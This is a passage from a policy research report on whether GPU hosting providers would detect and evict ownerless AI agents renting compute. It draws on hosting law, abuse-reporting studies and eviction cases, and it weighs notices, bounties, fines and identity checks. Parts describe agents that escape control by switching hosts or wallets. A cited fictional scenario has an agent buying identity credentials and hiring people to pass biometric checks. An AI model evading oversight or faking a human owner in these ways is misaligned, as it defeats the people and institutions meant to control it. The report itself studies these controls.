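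All three allegedly sold bulletproof hosting, which promises customers protection from complaints and police requests. These are government allegations, not court findings. The American order behind the listings lets the Treasury act against anyone who has provided material or technological support for serious cyberattacks, and its wording does not require proof that the supporter knew. An unwitting host could in theory be listed, but the three cases give no sign that governments have been looking for one.

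British money-laundering law is stricter than the hosting exemption that Britain inherited from the EU. Taking possession of money that one knows or suspects to be the proceeds of crime can be an offence. A seller who gives fair value normally has a defence, but not if the seller knows or suspects that the goods or services may help another person commit crimes. A British host that suspected its tenant was paying rent from scams might therefore be at risk just by collecting the rent, even if its suspicion fell well short of wilful blindness, the American standard. British courts do not appear to have decided whether an ownerless agent counts as "another person", a question that also arises in American law.

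### What CyberBunker's operators were convicted of

The clearest criminal case on a host's ignorance of its tenants is that of CyberBunker, a data centre in a former military bunker in Traben-Trarbach, Germany. Its operators advertised that they would host anything except child sexual abuse material and anything related to terrorism. Police raided it in September 2019 and found servers for drug markets and other criminal sites, including Wall Street Market, then one of the largest markets on the dark web.

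Prosecutors charged eight people with forming a criminal organisation and with aiding about 249,000 offences that customers committed through the servers. In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted all eight on the first charge and gave the main defendant five years and nine months in prison. It did not convict them of aiding the customers' offences, because it could not establish that they knew about the individual crimes and meant to support them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the judgment in 2023.

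The court punished the operators for organising a business around criminals, but it did not convict them of aiding crimes, even though they had sought out customers with something to hide. An ordinary GPU host that merely failed to ask questions would therefore be much harder to convict of aiding crimes.

The conviction still shows that a host can't rely on ignorance of the details if its business depends on serving criminals. A host that advertised to AI agents evicted by other hosts might face a similar conviction. Nobody has tested whether prosecutors could prove that such a business existed to support crime. Proving this could be difficult because some of those agents might be harmless and it isn't illegal for an agent to have no owner.

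### Rules about asking for a name

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and contact information, and make sure their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could assist cyberattacks.

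The proposal defined cloud services broadly enough that it might have covered an individual American renting out a GPU. An Akash host would have found it very hard to comply, because the software accepts a wallet address and gives the host no way to ask whether the customer is foreign, and an AI tenant would have had no name to give.

As far as public records show, the proposal has not become a binding rule. It rested on two presidential orders. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had prompted the AI reporting requirement, but the older order on identifying customers remained. Ball objected to anonymous cloud accounts in September 2026, which suggests that customers could still open them.

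Export controls do not cover most GPU leases, because renting out a chip remotely does not normally count as exporting it. But in guidance published in May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that cloud providers and their suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a customer would use advanced AI chips to train AI models for certain military or weapons purposes on behalf of companies based in China and some other countries.

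These rules define "knowledge" broadly enough to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a conscious disregard of the facts. A data centre renting out eight H100s to an anonymous tenant should therefore take warning signs of weapons work more seriously than it would under the test from the deep-fryer case. A hobbyist with an RTX 4090 is a less likely target, since one gaming card trains very little. These rules don't require either host to identify an agent that runs a small online business.

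### Who could sue over an eviction

A contract needs at least two legal parties. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows computer programs to form a contract even if nobody reviews it. Under that law the program is a tool, and the contract binds the person using it. If nobody is using the program, the host may have no contract with anyone. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, so an AI there could not sue in its own name.

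On Akash the question hardly matters for an ordinary lease, because either side may close it at any time and even a human tenant would have no claim. It matters more when a host has promised a notice period, or on Vast.ai, where the host commits to an end date. There, several people other than the agent might still be able to sue:

- A developer who shares the agent's wallet could claim to be the real tenant.
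- If the owner has died, the agent and its lease may belong to the owner's heirs, who might appear months later.
- Somebody may have set up a company to hold the agent's assets. The company could sue even if no human ran it day to day, although the tenant would then no longer be fully ownerless.
- The marketplace has its own agreement with the host and can enforce it whoever the tenant is.

A host could also evict a privacy-minded person by mistake, and that person could sue for breach of contract. The loss would usually be modest. A customer who was paying $2.84 an hour for each of eight H100s and had to pay 10% more elsewhere for the remaining thirty days would lose about $1,600, plus the cost of moving and any lost work. To sue, the customer would have to give up the anonymity that led to the mistake.

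A host may take on more legal risk by looking inside a tenant's container than by shutting it down. An agent that sells services could hold the names, messages or payment details of human customers, and European data protection law covers those people whether or not the agent has an owner. A host that copied the files to identify its tenant might be legally accountable to those customers.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires a host, under Article 17, to give a customer its reasons when it suspends or ends their service because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. The duty applies only if the host has the customer's electronic contact details. An Akash host that knows only a customer's wallet address may therefore be free to evict without explaining, but it would owe an explanation if it had collected an email address.

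If an agent has no owner, heir or company behind it, there is also nobody to sue for the money when a dishonest Akash host switches off the agent's server and keeps collecting from escrow.

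## How paid operators have behaved when warned or given a choice

Marketplace rules and the law let most hosts keep a tenant that causes no trouble, so what happens depends largely on the host. No published study appears to have followed a host that found an AI agent with no owner on its machine. The closest evidence comes from web hosts and landlords that outsiders warned about a customer, and from companies that chose to turn away paying customers.

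### What a complaint achieves

Criminals often spread malware through websites they have broken into. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, tested whether reporting such a site gets it cleaned up. They used reports that the public had sent to StopBadware, a non-profit anti-malware group, over two months in autumn 2011. They sent the people responsible for each infected site a detailed description of the infection, a minimal notice, or nothing.

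After one day, 32% of the infected sites with a detailed notice were clean, compared with 13% of those without one. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. The gap hardly changed after the first day, which suggests that most people who were going to act on a notice did so within a day.

Bare notices worked about as well as sending none, and a second notice from another source made no difference. A later randomised trial, *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, compared reports from an individual, a university and an established anti-malware organisation. Detailed reports again raised the cleanup rate, but the trial found no evidence that a better-known sender got better results. A stranger with good evidence might therefore persuade a GPU host as easily as a security firm could. A warning that a tenant has no owner, with no infected file or victim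 as evidence, would look much like a bare notice.

These trials probably overstate how readily a host would evict a tenant. When criminals hack a customer's website, the customer is a victim too, so a host that cleans up the site helps the customer and keeps the rent. A host that evicts an AI agent loses the rent without helping anyone in particular.

Complaints also compete for attention. An average-sized hosting company can easily receive thousands of abuse reports a day, according to *Abuse Reporting and the Fight Against Cybercrime* (Jhaveri, Cetin and colleagues, 2017), a review of more than 50 studies. Some hosts ignore these reports, while others ask for more. The companies studied in *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) had requested StopBadware's lists of infected web addresses, so they were probably more conscientious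 than most.

Hosts seem much less active when nobody has complained. Jhaveri and colleagues cite a study of shared hosting, in which many small websites run on one server. It concluded that most hosting companies ran no antivirus scans and did too little to detect malicious activity. A GPU host would have a harder task, because antivirus programs can recognise known malware but no program can detect that a tenant has no owner.

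### What MaxiDed charged for tolerance

Some hosts have built their business on tolerating complaints. In May 2018, Dutch and Thai police took down MaxiDed, a company registered in Dominica that advertised which kinds of abuse it allowed. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed its internal database, which ran from January 2011 to the takedown. The records matched what Dutch police had learned from more than two years of wiretapping, so they are unusually reliable for a criminal business.

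MaxiDed was a marketplace with no network of its own. Fourteen outside merchants offered servers from ordinary hosting companies at a markup, and MaxiDed kept 20% of each sale. For each server, the merchant ticked which of 12 kinds of abuse it would accept, such as pirated films, counterfeit pharmacies or network traffic with a forged source address. Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the hosting company shut the server down early.

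Merchants charged less extra for allowing abuse than researchers had expected. The median dedicated server cost $95 a month if the merchant did not allow abuse and $146 if it did, a markup of 54%. The markup was 40% for virtual servers, which share a machine with others. After MaxiDed's fee, the merchant kept about $41 a month of the extra charge on a dedicated server. Only the riskiest uses cost much more, with a median of $174 for servers that allowed forged traffic, compared with $50 for ordinary ones.

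A 54% markup would bring the data centre with eight H100s about $7,000 extra over thirty days, enough to cover a 35% chance of the assumed $20,000 loss from a harmful tenant. An orderly AI agent wouldn't pay such a premium, though, because its host doesn't know there is anything to tolerate.

Tolerating abuse did not make MaxiDed rich either. It took in $3.4 million over the whole period and had about $280,000 left after paying merchants and suppliers, or roughly $38,000 a year before wages and office costs. It lost money in its last two years. Its owners earned most of their money from DepFile, a file-sharing service they ran themselves on servers rented through MaxiDed. DepFile made about $4.4 million, and people used it to distribute child sexual abuse material, among other things.

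MaxiDed's staff cared more about price than conduct. They disliked customers who abused servers sold for ordinary use, because those customers should have bought the more expensive servers. When an original host suspended one customer's server after complaints, MaxiDed charged the customer a $300 "abuse fee" to restore it.

The 394 companies that supplied these servers resemble a GPU host more closely than MaxiDed does. They were legitimate businesses, and most merchants seem to have bought from them as ordinary retail customers, so they usually had no obvious reason to suspect the renter. Suppliers ended the leases early on about 20% of the servers that merchants had sold for abuse. Customers extended the leases on about 31%, and most of the rest ran until they expired.

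The suppliers can't have heard about most of the abuse, so the low rate of early closures doesn't prove that they were indifferent. The researchers checked MaxiDed's internet addresses against several industry blacklists, and no list flagged more than 9% of them in 2016 or 2017. Even so, hundreds of ordinary hosts rented machines to harmful customers for years and either didn't notice or didn't act.

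### Landlords who needed the rent

A randomised trial with landlords gives better evidence about eviction itself. San Diego police raided or searched 121 rental properties for drugs between June and November 1993. Eck and Wartell (1998), in *Improving the Management of Rental Properties with Drug Problems*, describe how they then assigned the properties at random to three groups:

- **No further contact.** The police did nothing more at 42 properties.
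- **A letter.** The owners of another 42 received a letter about the drug activity, with an offer of help. It warned that a court could close the property for up to a year and fine the owner up to $25,000 if the dealing continued.
- **A meeting.** The owners of the remaining 37 received a letter that emphasised legal action. A detective then arranged to inspect the property with them, usually alongside a city building-code officer, and worked out a plan to keep dealers away.

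Landlords evicted more drug offenders after a letter than after no contact, and the most after a meeting. The evidence for this pattern is moderate, because one statistical test found a significant trend across the groups and another did not. Meetings had a clearer effect on crime. Over the following 30 months, properties in the meeting group had about 60% fewer reported crimes than those with no further contact, after allowing for earlier crime. The letter group had about 13% fewer, which could be due to chance.

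These landlords had a lot in common with hobbyist GPU hosts. Individuals or partnerships owned 95% of the properties, and four-fifths of the properties had no permanent on-site manager. Almost half of the owners who answered said their costs exceeded the rent, and 72% said it was very or extremely important to have every unit let all year. Like the data centre that would have needed 20 days to refill its capacity, they had a strong financial reason not to ask questions about their tenants.

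The landlords' checks on new tenants were mostly about money. Credit and reference checks were the most common. None of the landlords checked for local criminal convictions, and more than a quarter ran no background check on the person whose home the police later raided.

The San Diego trial suggests that landlords who need the rent will still evict if the authorities confront them personally, offer help and threaten a penalty worse than losing the rent. In the malware experiments, detailed evidence alone made a difference, but the people responsible could usually fix the problem without losing a customer. The landlords had to give up a paying tenant to fix theirs, and more of them did so when the pressure was stronger.

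The trial doesn't show where the evicted dealers went, because Eck and Wartell counted crimes only at the properties themselves. It also can't show what landlords would have done about a quiet tenant, because the police had found drugs at 97% of the properties before the trial began. In the trial, as in the malware experiments and MaxiDed's early closures, somebody other than the landlord or host first discovered a problem, and an orderly AI agent never prompts that discovery.

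### When suppliers cut off the host

Some hosts have ignored complaints until a company they depended on cut them off. In 2008, according to Jhaveri and colleagues, the upstream suppliers of McColo, a host that spammers relied on, disconnected it from the internet. Spam fell significantly, but the spammers quickly moved elsewhere. In 2010, suppliers also disconnected Troyak, an internet provider whose customers ran many of the servers controlling a family of programs that stole bank details.

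An upstream supplier can disconnect a host without identifying the guilty tenant, and the host then loses every tenant at once. For the data centre with eight H100s, a month offline would cost nearly $12,000 in lost margin, several times more than a 5-day refill. A supplier's threat to disconnect can therefore make eviction the cheaper choice, even when the rent alone would favour keeping the tenant.

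Pressure from suppliers works best on hosts with few alternatives. MaxiDed's merchants spread their servers over so many companies that no single supplier could stop them, although 15 companies carried half of the servers they sold for abuse. Payment firms are suppliers too, and PayPal became much harder for MaxiDed to use during 2015. MaxiDed stopped accepting it in early 2018, after adding eight more cryptocurrencies. Payment firms can't put this pressure on a host that is paid in tokens.

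Suppliers are often reluctant to cut off customers. *Bad Gateway*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that monitors extremism, notes that extremist websites may run their own servers partly because infrastructure companies may be slower than social media platforms to cut them off. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks that flood them with traffic, did stop protecting the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022, but the forum was notorious by then. By contrast, a network company that supplies a GPU host would see only ordinary encrypted traffic from a well-behaved AI agent.

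Hosts that want to help the authorities may also have to keep a bad tenant for a while. When Dutch police were investigating Bredolab, a network of hijacked computers, the hosting company LeaseWeb helped them gather intelligence on the control servers it hosted. The police seized all 143 servers only afterward. A host doing this would look the same to outsiders as one that didn't care.

### Turning down work without a complaint

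People who rent out their gaming PCs' GPUs through Salad can refuse some kinds of work before anyone complains. According to Salad's help page *Workload Preferences*, some customers generate adult images, text or video, and owners can opt out of those jobs. Those who do may "earn a little less" when demand for adult jobs is high. Salad itself blocks the jobs in countries where possessing adult material is illegal.

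The owner decides whether to accept adult content by ticking a box, but never sees the job, which runs in an isolated container that Salad wipes afterwards. Salad can't see the images either. According to PC Gamer's *An AI company has been generating porn with gamers' idle GPU time*, moderators on Salad's chat server said that the company counts every job using the image generator Stable Diffusion as adult content. An owner who refuses adult content therefore also gives up income from harmless pictures.

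Owners' choices probably depend more on the default setting than on disgust at the work. PC Gamer's reporter installed the software and found that it opted him in to adult work unless he changed the settings by hand, an option he thought users could easily miss, but the moderators maintained that the default was off. Salad hasn't said how many owners opted out or how much they lost. A job that one owner refuses presumably still gets done on another PC on the network.

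Salad also pays owners to share their internet connection, which in effect makes the PC a paid exit node, a computer that passes on other people's traffic under its owner's IP address. Salad says it limits this traffic to mainstream services such as Netflix and Hulu. It doesn't say why, but police or copyright holders objecting to more controversial traffic would probably contact the PC's owner first. Salad set this limit for all owners, and nobody appears to have measured what it or other paid exit operators give up by restricting traffic.

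In December 2023, 404 Media reported that OctoML, which generated images on Amazon's servers for the AI-art platform Civitai, had internally acknowledged that some of them "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how OctoML added a strict filter within days and then dropped Civitai as a customer. OctoML cited its commitment to responsible AI, but its executives had known about the images before the report, which suggests that the company acted more because of the publicity than because of the images themselves. Criminal law may also have influenced the decision, given what the images showed.

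Nobody has published the amount that OctoML gave up when it dropped the Civitai work it found too embarrassing. Civitai announced a potential replacement within days, and a Civitai spokesperson later said that Salad, which runs jobs on gamers' PCs, was handling part of its image generation.

Banks have behaved similarly. Jhaveri and colleagues cite research that found banks quick to pursue websites impersonating their own brand but less active against websites recruiting people to launder the stolen money. A fake site damages the reputation of the bank it impersonates, while the cost of money laundering is spread across many banks. A GPU host likewise bears little of the harm its tenant does to strangers.

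SourceHut, a service that hosts software projects, acted more clearly from conscience. DeVault (2022), in *SourceHut terms of service updates, cryptocurrency-related projects to be removed*, announced that the service would ban cryptocurrency and blockchain projects from 2023. He argued that they were mostly used for fraud and hurt people who were already struggling financially. He banned the whole category, accepting that it might include a few legitimate projects. A host with similar objections to ownerless agents could adopt the same kind of rule, but it would be harder to apply, because SourceHut can read a public project's description, whereas a GPU host usually has to guess what a tenant is doing.

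### Hetzner and the Solana validators

The largest known eviction of paying, lawful tenants took place on 2 November 2022, when Hetzner, a large German hosting company, blocked the servers of crypto companies and hobbyists running validators for the Solana blockchain. Validators are computers that check transactions and earn fees. The Block's *1,000 Solana validators go offline as Hetzner blocks server access* put the number of validators affected at more than 1,000. About 22% of the tokens that secure the network were attached to validators that had gone offline.

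CryptoSlate's *Cloud service provider Hetzner blocks access for Solana validators over TOS breach* (2022) reported that Hetzner had told a customer that the customer was breaking its terms of service, which prohibited crypto activity. Hetzner did not immediately answer The Block's questions, so it is uncertain whether it had other motives. Validators may have used more disk space and bandwidth than the flat monthly rent was meant to cover, which would have given Hetzner a reason to object to them, but this is a guess.

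Hetzner had also enforced its rule unevenly. An observer who monitored Solana through August estimated that about 40% of its validators ran on Hetzner, so the company had been collecting rent from them for months. When it removed the Solana validators, it was still hosting about 12% of the Ethereum nodes that ran on hosting services.

The income Hetzner lost by evicting Solana validators is unknown. MaxiDed's median price for an ordinary dedicated server was $95 a month, and at that rate 1,000 servers would bring in about $1.1 million a year. Validators need powerful machines, so they probably brought in more, though Hetzner could rent the servers to others. The eviction disrupted most tenants only briefly. CryptoPotato (2022) reported the next day that many validators were already running again with rival companies, and the Solana network never stopped.

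### Ethereum's sanctions filter

In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that obscures payments. Ethereum's validators, and anyone else who added blocks of transactions to the network, then had to decide whether to leave out payments involving it. Like an ownerless agent, Tornado Cash was a paying customer that may have had nobody in control of it.

For most validators, companies called builders chose the transactions and assembled the blocks. Intermediaries called relays passed the blocks to the validator, which committed to the best-paying offer before seeing what was inside. A validator could influence the contents mainly through its choice of relays.

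Many Ethereum operators chose relays that filtered out sanctioned transactions. *SoK* (2022), a survey of the relay market, found that one relay, run by the company Flashbots, had carried nearly 80% of Ethereum's blocks, and that several relays claimed to exclude sanctioned transactions. *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) reports that 79% of all Ethereum blocks complied with the sanctions at one point, based on data from the tracking site MEV Watch. It attributes this to the relay market's dominance and compliance with the sanctions.

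The relays filtered transactions because they feared the law, but that fear probably doesn't explain why each validator did. Validators who connected to the most popular relay usually wanted the best-paying blocks, and those blocks were already filtered. Excluding Tornado Cash cost validators almost nothing because it affected few payments.

*Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that every relay had let some sanctioned transactions through, including those that had promised not to, although these let through far fewer. The relays that had made the promise at first supplied more than 80% of the blocks built this way, but their share later fell as other relays carried more.

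Even at its peak, the filter would mostly have delayed payments. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so if 79% of blocks excluded a transaction and the rest accepted it, the sender would wait about five blocks on average, or just under a minute. The fee would go to the validator who included the transaction, and those who had refused it would get nothing from it.

The main legal reason to filter ended when the sanctions were lifted in March 2025. *Why Ethereum Needs Fairness Mechanisms that Do Not Depend on Participants' Altruism* (2026), a study of how many validators behave selflessly, could not test their willingness to censor because interactions with sanctioned addresses were already rare before then.

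An evicted agent looking for another GPU host would have similar odds. If ten Akash hosts could fill its order and each independently had a 79% chance of refusing, the agent would still get at least one bid about 91% of the time. Its odds would be much worse if the hosts all used the same filtering software, because their refusals would no longer be independent.

### How close these cases come to a quiet AI tenant

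| Case | What moved the operator | Income given up | Did the activity move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People responsible for hacked websites | Detailed evidence from outsiders | Usually none | Not measured |
| MaxiDed's suppliers | Complaints about abuse | Later rent on about 20% of the servers sold for abuse | Customers treated servers as replaceable |
| San Diego landlords | Police help and the threat of closure | Rent until a new tenant arrived | Not measured |
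| McColo's suppliers | Public attention to ignored complaints | One customer's fees | Yes, quickly |
| Salad's PC owners | Personal taste, or the default setting | "A little", according to Salad | Presumably to other PCs |
| OctoML | Press exposure, possibly criminal law | Unknown | Apparently, with a possible replacement within days |
| Hetzner | A breach of its terms | Rent on more than 1,000 servers | Yes, much of it within a day |
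| Ethereum's relays and validators | Sanctions law, and convenience for validators | Very little | To blocks without the filter |

In each case, someone had already identified what the operator was supposed to object to, whether an infected file, a drug raid, a sanctioned address or a category of customer. None of these operators is known to have searched its paying customers for a danger nobody had identified, which a host would have to do to investigate an orderly agent.

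Hetzner's removal of Solana validators is the closest case to a host evicting a tenant that had done no harm. It shows that a big host will give up rent to enforce its own rule without a court order or police visit. However, that rule was already written down, and Hetzner could identify the validators because they are visible to the rest of Solana's network. A GPU host would need both a rule against ownerless agents and a way to recognise them. Hetzner also had many other customers, while the data centre with one server of eight H100s would lose all its income by evicting its tenant.

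The Tornado Cash filter is the closest match to what a host on Akash can see, which is a wallet address and a payment. Validators did not need a victim to complain about a particular transaction. The Treasury had published the addresses, and most validators refused them without having to think about it. An ownerless agent that has committed no crime is not on such a list.

People who rent out their machines through Salad are the best match for the hobbyist, since they earn small sums from work they can't inspect. Salad lets them opt out of work they find distasteful in return for a lower income, and some may accept. This depends on Salad knowing roughly what kind of customer it has, so an option to refuse ownerless agents would do nothing if Salad couldn't tell an agent from a company.

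MaxiDed's suppliers are the most useful comparison for a host that does nothing, because police seized the records of the whole marketplace and researchers could count the hosts that kept harmful customers as well as those that cut them off. Hetzner and OctoML were in the news because they acted. Hosts that quietly keep a paying tenant don't make the news, so the public cases make eviction look more common than it is.

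Even the 20% early-closure rate among MaxiDed's suppliers probably overstates how often a host would close an orderly agent's server early, because those closures followed complaints about spam, piracy and attacks. The rate was about 16% for servers on which MaxiDed's merchants had not allowed abuse. Some of those customers had broken the rules anyway, so that figure also includes tenants who gave somebody a reason to complain.

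## What would make hosts act against a tenant that causes no trouble

Operators who gave up paying customers usually did so in response to a complaint, a police raid or a published list. An AI agent that causes no trouble prompts none of these, so someone would first have to find it, and the host would then need a reason to give up the rent. Even then, evicting the agent would achieve little if another host accepted it the same day.

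### Kraakman's conditions

Legal scholars have studied a version of this problem since the 1980s. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented a wrong but were not its main perpetrators or beneficiaries. He called them gatekeepers because they can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate. Accountants whose clients commit fraud are a standard example. A GPU host fits the definition too, since an agent cannot run without a machine.

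Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, lists the four conditions under which Kraakman thought such liability appropriate:

- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties cannot deter it.
- Gatekeepers have too little private incentive to prevent it.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whoever else it could turn to.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost.

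Penalties are unlikely to deter an ownerless agent, since nobody can jail it and it has no owner to pay its fines. An orderly tenant may have done something serious, but it has broken no rule that its host can see. To make hosts act, a legislature would have to make running without an owner an offence in itself, which Dean Ball opposes, or hold hosts liable only for agents that investigators had linked to crimes elsewhere.

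Private incentives are clearly too weak, because a host with no evidence against its tenant loses money by evicting it.

Hosts do not meet the requirements of reliability and cheap detection well. Eviction is unreliable because an evicted agent can order another machine. Detection is expensive even on generous assumptions. If, as in the earlier example, one tenant in 1,000 is the kind of agent the law targets, and a half-hour check catches half of them, the data centre would need about 2,000 checks to find one. Those checks would cost $50,000 and wrongly flag about 20 other customers. An agent that behaved just like a small company would be harder to find.

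Kraakman also distinguished the roles a gatekeeper can play. In Zittrain's summary, a whistleblower reports suspicions to the authorities, a bouncer turns away anyone who fails a simple test, and a chaperone knows a client well enough to watch and influence it over time. An accountant can be a chaperone, but a host that sees only a wallet address and a sealed container can at most be a bouncer, applying a test that someone else supplies.

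### Telling the host which tenant

An official notice would make a host act on a single lease. An authority would name the lease, describe what the tenant had done and set a deadline for ending the lease, so the host would not have to search for the agent or judge it. There is some evidence that notices work. Detailed reports got hacked websites cleaned up sooner, and San Diego landlords evicted more drug offenders after a visit from a detective. The main objection is that, legally, the notice is only a request if the agent has committed no crime.

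The authority would still have to find the agent. Qu and colleagues suggest monitoring for unusual patterns in how software obtains computing resources. On Akash, an investigator could look for wallets that open similar leases with many hosts at regular intervals. Reid and colleagues discuss a more ambitious method, mapping how agents influence one another to spot dangerous concentrations of capability, but say the infrastructure for using it in open environments does not exist.

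Many hosts could screen tenants against a shared list of flagged wallets, as they can with sanctions lists. Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional includes blacklisting criminal agents in a similar way. An agent that opened a new wallet would have to move its money there, and on a public blockchain investigators can often trace the transfer. Adding every wallet that received the agent's money to the list would catch more agents, but it would also flag people the agent had paid for honest work.

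Freezing the agent's money could end its lease without the host's help, once the escrow ran out. Hu and Fangting expect control over ownerless agents to move to the edges of the blockchain, where the companies that issue stablecoins can freeze the coins. A freeze would work slowly against an agent that has paid a month ahead, and it wouldn't work against one that holds bitcoin, as Dogariu and Pouwelse's file-sharing servers do, because bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it.

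Regulators might also turn to the authors of the hosts' software. Zittrain predicted in 2006 that as networks lost the intermediaries courts had relied on, those seeking control would press software authors instead, whom he considered a "less palatable" target. On Akash, a default filter in the bidding program would probably reach more hosts than individual letters would. Hosts could switch it off, though, and whoever maintained the default list would have considerable power over who can rent a GPU.

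### What a bounty would have to pay

A bounty would pay a host for a verified report that its tenant is an ownerless agent. If a notice has already named the lease, the payment only has to cover the cost of eviction. If the host has to do the searching, it must also cover all the checks that found nothing. A fine for ignoring a notice works the other way round, and has to be at least

$$F = \frac{E}{p}$$

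where E is the cost of eviction and p is the chance that a host that ignores the notice actually has to pay.

The table applies this to the two hosts from the worked cases. Finding a new tenant for the machine takes 6 hours in a tight market and 20 days in a slack one.

| Smallest payment or fine that would work | Hobbyist, tight | Hobbyist, slack | Data centre, tight | Data centre, slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
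| Bounty, if a notice names the lease | $1.20 | $96 | $99 | $7,920 |
| Bounty, if software flags leases and a person checks those | $211 | $306 | $624 | $8,445 |
| Bounty, if a person checks every lease | $20,001 | $20,096 | $50,099 | $57,920 |
| Fine, if half of those who ignore a notice pay | $2.40 | $192 | $198 | $15,840 |
| Fine, if one in ten pays | $12 | $960 | $990 | $79,200 |

The figures for software are based on the assumption that it is as accurate as the half-hour check and costs almost nothing to run. A person would then have to look at only about 21 flagged leases for each agent found.

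Even the largest bounty here would not persuade an individual host to search. A data centre that signs one lease a month would need 167 years to make 2,000 checks, and a hobbyist with a new tenant every day would need more than five years. Bounties make more sense for a marketplace company or an outside investigator who can check thousands of leases.

Bounties also invite fraud, because a reward of several thousand dollars could lead people to create the agents it was meant to remove. An Akash host that rents its own machine pays the rent to itself. It could start an agent there, give up control of the agent's keys, and report it. Verification might not expose this, because by then the agent really would have no owner.

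The agent's own money could fund the bounty. Hu and Fangting predict markets in which whoever recaptures an ownerless agent becomes its owner, much as hunters can acquire wild animals. Qu and colleagues suggest that the law could let authorities seize an agent's funds or require it to post a bond. A bond of thirty days' rent on the data centre's eight H100s would be about $13,000, enough to cover the cost of eviction even in a slack market. But a host that could claim its tenant's deposit would have a strong reason to declare the tenant ownerless, and a human tenant who valued privacy could contest this only by coming forward.

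### What a fine would have to threaten

The EU's maximum fine is about $9,500 for the data centre and $160 for the hobbyist. In a tight market, it would make eviction cheaper than ignoring a notice even if only about 1% of the hosts that ignored one had to pay. In a slack market, the authorities would have to collect the maximum from about 84% of such data centres and 61% of such hobbyists to have the same effect, and the paperwork for each hobbyist would probably cost the regulator more than $160.

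Spending money to find AI agents may do more than spending the same amount to punish them. Huang, in a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that gatekeepers, whose job is to stop wrongdoing, have less reason to try if the state punishes wrongdoers harshly but catches few of them, because the state rarely discovers whom they let through. An ownerless agent may also not respond to harsher punishment.

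Removing a host's legal immunity would expose it to lawsuits over what its tenant did to other people. Spier and Van Loo (2025) make a strong general case for holding platforms liable. They argue that courts and legislators were wrong to assume both that market incentives are enough to make platforms police bad actors and that liability inevitably chills innovation. Their first point has some support here, because a host loses revenue by evicting a paying tenant but bears little of the harm that tenant does to strangers.

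The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, makes the classic objection that liability and monitoring costs discourage intermediaries from serving users (CDT 2012). A one-day lease earns the hobbyist a margin of $4.80, so if one tenant in 1,000 were harmful, an average liability of $4,800 per harmful tenant would wipe out the profit from all 1,000. For the data centre, which earns $396 a day, the average liability would have to reach $396,000 to have the same effect. The hobbyist's sensible response would be to stop accepting anonymous customers.

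A rule that made hosts liable only after they ignored a notice would largely avoid this problem, because a host could accept strangers without fearing a lawsuit over each one. It would still have little effect on a hobbyist with no savings to lose.

Upstream suppliers can put pressure on hosts, including hobbyists. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes how regulators already make some companies write inspection rights into their contracts and pressure or punish business partners that break the rules. A data centre could similarly require its resellers to act on notices. A month offline would cost the data centre in the worked example nearly $12,000, so in a tight market a 1% chance of disconnection would be enough to make eviction the cheaper choice. In a slack market, the chance would have to be about two in three. A hobbyist would lose only $144 in GPU income, but the whole household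 would lose its internet connection. Van Loo warns that a badly designed system of this kind creates unaccountable authority. Cutting off a host also cuts off its innocent tenants.

### Protecting hosts that evict in good faith

On some marketplaces, the penalty for breaking a lease matters more than the idle time. If TensorDock treated an eviction as a one-day outage, the data centre would pay a $2,160 penalty on top of $99 in lost margin. Protection from the penalty would cut the cost of eviction by more than 95%. In a slack market, it would cut the cost only from $10,080 to $7,920, so protection alone would rarely change the host's decision. On Akash, a host that had promised a notice period would also need an exception in the software.

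*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) assesses a similar promise of immunity for financial gatekeepers, proposed by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels and modelled on money-laundering rules. Firms would have to report any client they suspected of wrongdoing, and those that did so in good faith would be immune from later claims arising from the information. The proposal is attractive because a duty triggered by suspicion alone makes it harder for a firm to protect itself by choosing not to find out more.

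Tuch finds the immunity hard to calibrate. A firm that reports a suspicion has in effect admitted that it saw warning signs, so if the immunity is narrow, it may have to investigate further to avoid liability. If the immunity is broad, the firm can file its report and stop checking. Tuch still supports the proposal, and would encourage gatekeepers working on the same transaction to pool what they know, since each may see too little to become suspicious. Pooling would suit GPU hosts, because ten hosts that each have one lease with the same agent might together recognise a pattern that none could see alone.

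A host could also misuse good-faith protection to evict a tenant and charge someone else more. When rents rose sharply in early 2026, evicting a tenant who had locked in the old price could have earned the data centre more than $26,000. A marketplace could guard against this by protecting only evictions that follow an official notice, or by refusing protection to a host that relets the machine at a higher price.

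### Names for customers, identities for agents

If marketplaces had to identify their customers, an agent with no person behind it would stand out before it got a machine. A marketplace could check each customer once for all its hosts. If each host ran its own $1 check, it would lose about a fifth of the hobbyist's margin on a one-day lease, and honest customers would have to be checked again by each new host.

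Identity checks may also bother honest customers more than agents. Huang's analysis assumes that stricter checks burden wrongdoers more than the innocent, but an AI agent can fill in forms indefinitely, while a person who values privacy may give up. In a fictional scenario by Hu and Fangting, an agent buys identity credentials on a grey market and hires people to sit for its biometric scans, so the register shows a verified human owner whom nobody can ever meet. Every added check makes a fake human identity more valuable, and hiring a stranger to sign up for an account is already easy.

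Ball's lasting identifiers for agents would give hosts a record of a tenant's conduct, so they would not have to guess. They are also the only measure here that would let a law-abiding ownerless agent show that it deserves to stay.

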